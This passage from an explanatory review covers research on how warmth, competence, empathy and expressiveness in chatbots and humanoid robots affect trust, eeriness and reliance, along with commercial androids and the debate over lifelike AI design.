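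For 58 participants, the chatbot's instructions varied its warmth and competence, each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, they varied its cognitive empathy, which is working out what somebody feels, and its affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. If a user's friend has stopped answering messages, a chatbot with cognitive empathy might say that the silence must be confusing after such a good weekend together. One with affective empathy might say that it feels sad too.

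The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose between the minimal and maximal settings.

| What the researchers increased | Human likeness | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Competence | not reliable | 2.31 | 3.02 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | not reliable | not reliable |

Warmth made the chatbot seem human and made people feel closer to it. Affective empathy also mainly made people feel closer to the chatbot, without making them trust it more or find it more useful. Competence did make people trust it.

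Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium settings. Going from medium to maximal competence added only 0.34 points of trust, and the same step in warmth produced no reliable gain in trust or human likeness. The large effect of competence may therefore mostly reflect distrust of incompetent chatbots. Each participant also encountered every combination of settings, which made the differences easier to notice than they would be for someone who uses one chatbot every day.

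Kadambi and colleagues also report that personal topics, such as relationships, strengthened these effects. Their detailed results give little support to this claim, because the topic explained little additional variation and no direct comparison between topics remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Trust that people report and trust that they act on

Participants in these two experiments only reported their impressions. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent*, which covers 53 studies, finds the same in most research on eeriness and trust. Most of the studies used still pictures or imaginary situations, with little real-time interaction, and measured trust by asking about it. Reported trust can differ from what people do. Someone who finds an android pharmacist creepy might report little trust in it but still take the dose it recommends, while someone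 who finds it charming might report more trust but check everything it says against the leaflet.

In an experiment by Kulms and Kopp, which the review describes, people reported more trust in an adviser that looked more human, but whether they acted on its advice depended on the quality of the advice, not the adviser's appearance. In another experiment in the review, by Natarajan and Gombolay, people took a timed maths quiz with hints from one of several robots. Humanlike features such as gestures and voice increased their trust, which the researchers measured with questionnaires.

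Many of the 53 studies link uncanniness to lower trust, while others find no effect. Some of the disagreement comes from studies that tried to measure the uncanny valley's effect on trust but never produced a valley. The review discusses strict criteria proposed by Lay and colleagues for recognising one. Researchers should show people at least five levels of human likeness, have people rate that likeness independently, measure eeriness directly, and find the dip between 50 and 100 percent human. The last criterion is probably too strict, since it would rule out the 2020 curve for robot faces, whose lowest point was nearer the mechanical end.

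### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

In July 2026, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues reported in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* an experiment that measured reliance directly. Fifty men sat one at a time opposite Pepper, a humanoid robot, in sessions of about two and a half hours. A hidden operator controlled the robot from a script. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, one version of the robot made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening, and the other used the same words but stayed motionless.

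Each man met the same version of Pepper three times. They chatted for four minutes about topics such as travel or music, and then made decisions together. In one task, the man chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In the other, he ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing Pepper's criticism. The study measured Pepper's influence by how often he changed his mind in its favour. In the first two meetings, Pepper's reasoning was sound. In the third, it interrupted him, wandered off the subject, argued illogically and asked him to repeat himself.

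These errors cut Pepper's influence by more than half and lowered reported trust in both versions. When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in parts of the prefrontal cortex that people use to think about other minds, but this didn't happen with the motionless one. Oxytocin, a hormone that researchers associate with bonding, also rose. Men with more oxytocin trusted the expressive Pepper less and followed its suggestions less often. Topoglu and colleagues suggest that the hormone was a sign of vigilance here, and that people treated the errors as bad behaviour by a social partner instead of a fault in a machine.

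It is less clear that expressiveness made people trust the robot less after its mistakes. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive version. But four of the researchers, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to them. The evidence that the expressive robot affected people differently is mainly a chain of correlations, from brain activity to oxytocin to trust to behaviour, and the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

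The errors came in the last meeting, after the men had been in the laboratory a long time, and tiredness or irritation could affect both hormones and patience. Topoglu and colleagues checked their results with the order varied and found small effects in the same direction. With about 25 men per version and no women, the experiment provides little evidence about people in general. The mistakes were also bad manners and bad arguments, which people easily take personally. People might respond to a robot that dropped a cup the same way whether or not it nodded.

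Other research has also found that charm doesn't make up for errors. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, a study of robots that don't look human, people had the least trust in the ones that behaved incorrectly. Expressiveness does have some benefits. The men engaged more deeply with the expressive Pepper, and in a 2013 experiment cited in the review of eeriness and trust, people liked a robot better when it gestured, even if its gestures only partly matched its words.

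### Anger on behalf of an eerie robot

People may still sympathize with a robot that makes them uneasy. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed each of 201 people one of three videos of someone mistreating a robot. In one, a person broke the legs of a six-legged "spider" one at a time. In another, people repeatedly knocked over a simple two-legged robot by kicking and pushing it. In the third, they hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid made by Unitree. Participants rated the robot and their own feelings on seven-point scales, and software scanned their webcam video for angry expressions.

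| | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human it seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Eeriness compared with the spider | 0 | +0.69 | +0.30 |
| Anger people reported | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt people reported | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the two-legged robot was in the uncanny valley and that its uncanniness made people more protective. Its place in the valley is doubtful, because people did not reliably rate the humanoid as more human or less eerie than the two-legged robot, although they did find it less spine-tingling. People also rated the robots after watching the abuse, and a machine that keeps getting up after somebody kicks it could seem eerie for that reason alone. The videos differed in the attacks as well as the robots.

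The angry expressions are hard to interpret too. People reported almost equal anger about the two-legged robot and the humanoid, but the software detected angry expressions mostly in those who watched the two-legged one. Some of them may have been frowning in concentration. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that eeriness suppresses sympathy. Several people who watched the spider video felt sorry for the robot while insisting that it felt nothing, and called their own reaction irrational. Like the polite computer users at Stanford, they responded to the machine in ways that didn't match their beliefs about it.

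### Moya, the U1 and a robot that cries

Companies have begun to sell androids. The Chinese company DroidUp unveiled Moya, a walking android that is 165 centimetres tall and weighs 32 kilograms. A camera behind its eyes helps it respond to people with small facial movements, and its skin stays between 32 and 36 degrees Celsius. DroidUp's founder, Li Qingdu, said in a video quoted by New Atlas that a robot that serves people should be warm, "almost like a living being". The prosthetic hand Mori described was eerie partly because it was cold, and heated skin removes that cause.

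The Asia Business Daily's *165 cm, 32 kg... "Moya, It's Unsettling Because It Looks Too Human"* cites a South China Morning Post report that some Chinese social media users marvelled at the robot's realism, while others were uncomfortable because its movements were too much like a person's. TechRadar's *The world's first 'biomimetic AI robot' just strolled in* called it "super-creepy" in its headline. The complaint about movement seems to conflict with Mori's view that unease comes from falling short of human likeness, not from getting too close. But viewers may say "too human" when what bothers them is that something is slightly off.

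In September 2026, an audience member in Shanghai asked whether a robot called Yansyn-X2 could cry, and a few seconds later it made a sad face and shed a single tear, according to PCWPlus' *Túlléptünk egy újabb határt*. PCWPlus found it understandable that many people would find this unpleasant, and Vătu (2026) made a similar judgment in the headline *Humanoid Robots Are Getting Even Creepier (This One Can Cry On Command)*. Gray and Wegner's theory would explain the unease as a response to apparent sadness. But the audience had just heard the request, so the tear can hardly have persuaded them that the robot was sad. They may have been uneasy because it cried on request, as people can be when an actor weeps on cue and then stops.

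These are the reactions of journalists and people commenting on short videos, and "creepy" makes a good headline. People who meet a humanoid in person seem to be less uniform. In *First impressions of a humanoid social robot*, researchers let visitors to an innovation festival talk with a Pepper running ChatGPT, and the 88 who gave feedback had mixed feelings about its body, its movements and the kind of connection it offered. At the University of Potsdam, too, researchers concluded that interaction is decisive for whether people accept robots, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft?*

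Orders suggest that some buyers aren't put off by lifelike robots. In June 2026 the Chinese company UBTech launched the U1, a series of full-size robots with lifelike skin and expressive faces, priced from 119,800 yuan (about $17,600). UBTECH (2026) also promised to donate 100 robots to mental well-being programmes. Qiaoyi Li reports in *China's UBTech launches AI-powered lifelike companion robots* that the company had 13,361 orders. That is nearly half of the roughly 28,000 humanoids that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese manufacturers to sell in 2026, according to Dao Insights' *Chinese company launches emotional companion robot amid humanoid robotics boom*. But the order count comes from the company itself, and it includes any orders for showrooms as well as those from people who want company at home. Private buyers have seen the robot only in advertisements or at demonstrations, and may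 feel differently after living with it for a month.

### The dispute over lifelike design

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that companies should not build AI that seems conscious. In an August 2025 essay, he predicted that people would believe the illusion strongly enough to campaign for AI rights, and that some would lose touch with reality because of it. He wants AI that is useful and good company but never presents itself as a person.

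Li Qingdu, who makes companion robots, by contrast thinks a robot should feel alive so that people can connect with it. UBTech's chief executive, Zhou Jian, hopes its robots will offer emotional support, conversation and shared experiences, and told Chinese media that the next generation may fall in love with humanoid robots. Others defend lifelike machines as easier to use, because people already know how to talk to someone who nods and looks at them.

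First meetings provide little support for Suleyman's prediction. About half of the people who read that Jackie had deep emotions declined to call it a warm, empathetic entity after 15 minutes of conversation, and the share of Americans who think that some AI is sentient has barely changed since 2021. However, only two of Banks and Li's participants regularly used a companion. Suleyman is concerned about people who talk to a companion every day for months, and an experiment with passers-by can't show how this affects them.

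Suleyman's recommendation doesn't depend on the prediction, because people can be harmed without believing that a chatbot is conscious. Banks and Li note that users suffer real loss when a company changes the model behind their companion or shuts it down. Kadambi and colleagues point out that people may tell a chatbot more when they think of it as a friend, although the information goes to a company. Suleyman's remedy also wouldn't be enough by itself, because a chatbot that never claimed to be conscious could still be warm and remember personal details, and users could still lose it if its maker went bankrupt.

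Lifelike design has some support as a way to provide companionship. People rated Jackie higher on connection when they thought it had a mind, and warmth made a chatbot feel closer. Banks and Li cite work in which AI companions reduced loneliness, at least temporarily, about as much as talking to a person did, but they also cite studies in which companions made loneliness or well-being worse. The case for lifelike design is weaker for ease of use. Expressiveness held people's attention, but competence did most to make a chatbot useful, and nodding did not preserve Pepper's influence once its advice was bad.

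People can also be comfortable with an adviser that makes their decisions worse, or uneasy with one that would improve them. Suppose someone makes 7 good decisions out of 10 alone. If they are charmed into following every suggestion from an adviser that is right 6 times out of 10, they will be more at ease but make worse decisions. If they ignore an adviser that is right 9 times out of 10 because they find it creepy, they miss two good decisions out of every ten. Ewart de Visser, one of the researchers behind the Pepper experiment, says that trust should be "calibrated rather than simply maximized". The same is true of comfort, since people who enjoyed humanlike voice assistants more saw less security risk in them.

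Some laws now require reminders that a chatbot isn't human. Banks and Li suspect that such reminders deprive people of real support by making them more sceptical. Their experiment can't show this, because every participant read either that Jackie had a mind or that Jackie had none. Without a group that read neither, we can't tell whether the mindless description lowered the ratings or the minded one raised them. Denying all mind and emotion also goes further than saying "you are talking to an AI". Kleinert and colleagues, whom Banks and Li cite, found more directly that AI was better than people at creating closeness in emotional conversations, but only when it was labelled as human. So disclosure probably does reduce closeness somewhat. Whether users are worse off for that depends on what the closeness would have done for them, and the evidence on loneliness is mixed.

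Designers may be able to build a chatbot that neither seems cold nor pretends to feel. Kadambi and colleagues' results suggest that it can leave out affective empathy, the claim to share a user's feelings, without losing trust or usefulness. It could keep cognitive empathy, which increased people's trust. Without affective empathy, the chatbot would seem slightly less human and probably feel less close, which Suleyman wants but makers of companions would regret.

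A robot can also comfort someone without having a human face. An'an, a robot shaped like a panda cub, is made for elderly people, pupils in special education and people under stress. XJTLU's *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (2026) describes a loud bang startling a woman in a Shenzhen nursing home. An'an turns and gently asks whether it frightened her, and she pats the robot and smiles. The robot does not claim to feel fear itself. The story comes from the university that helped to develop An'an, and it describes a single favourable incident.
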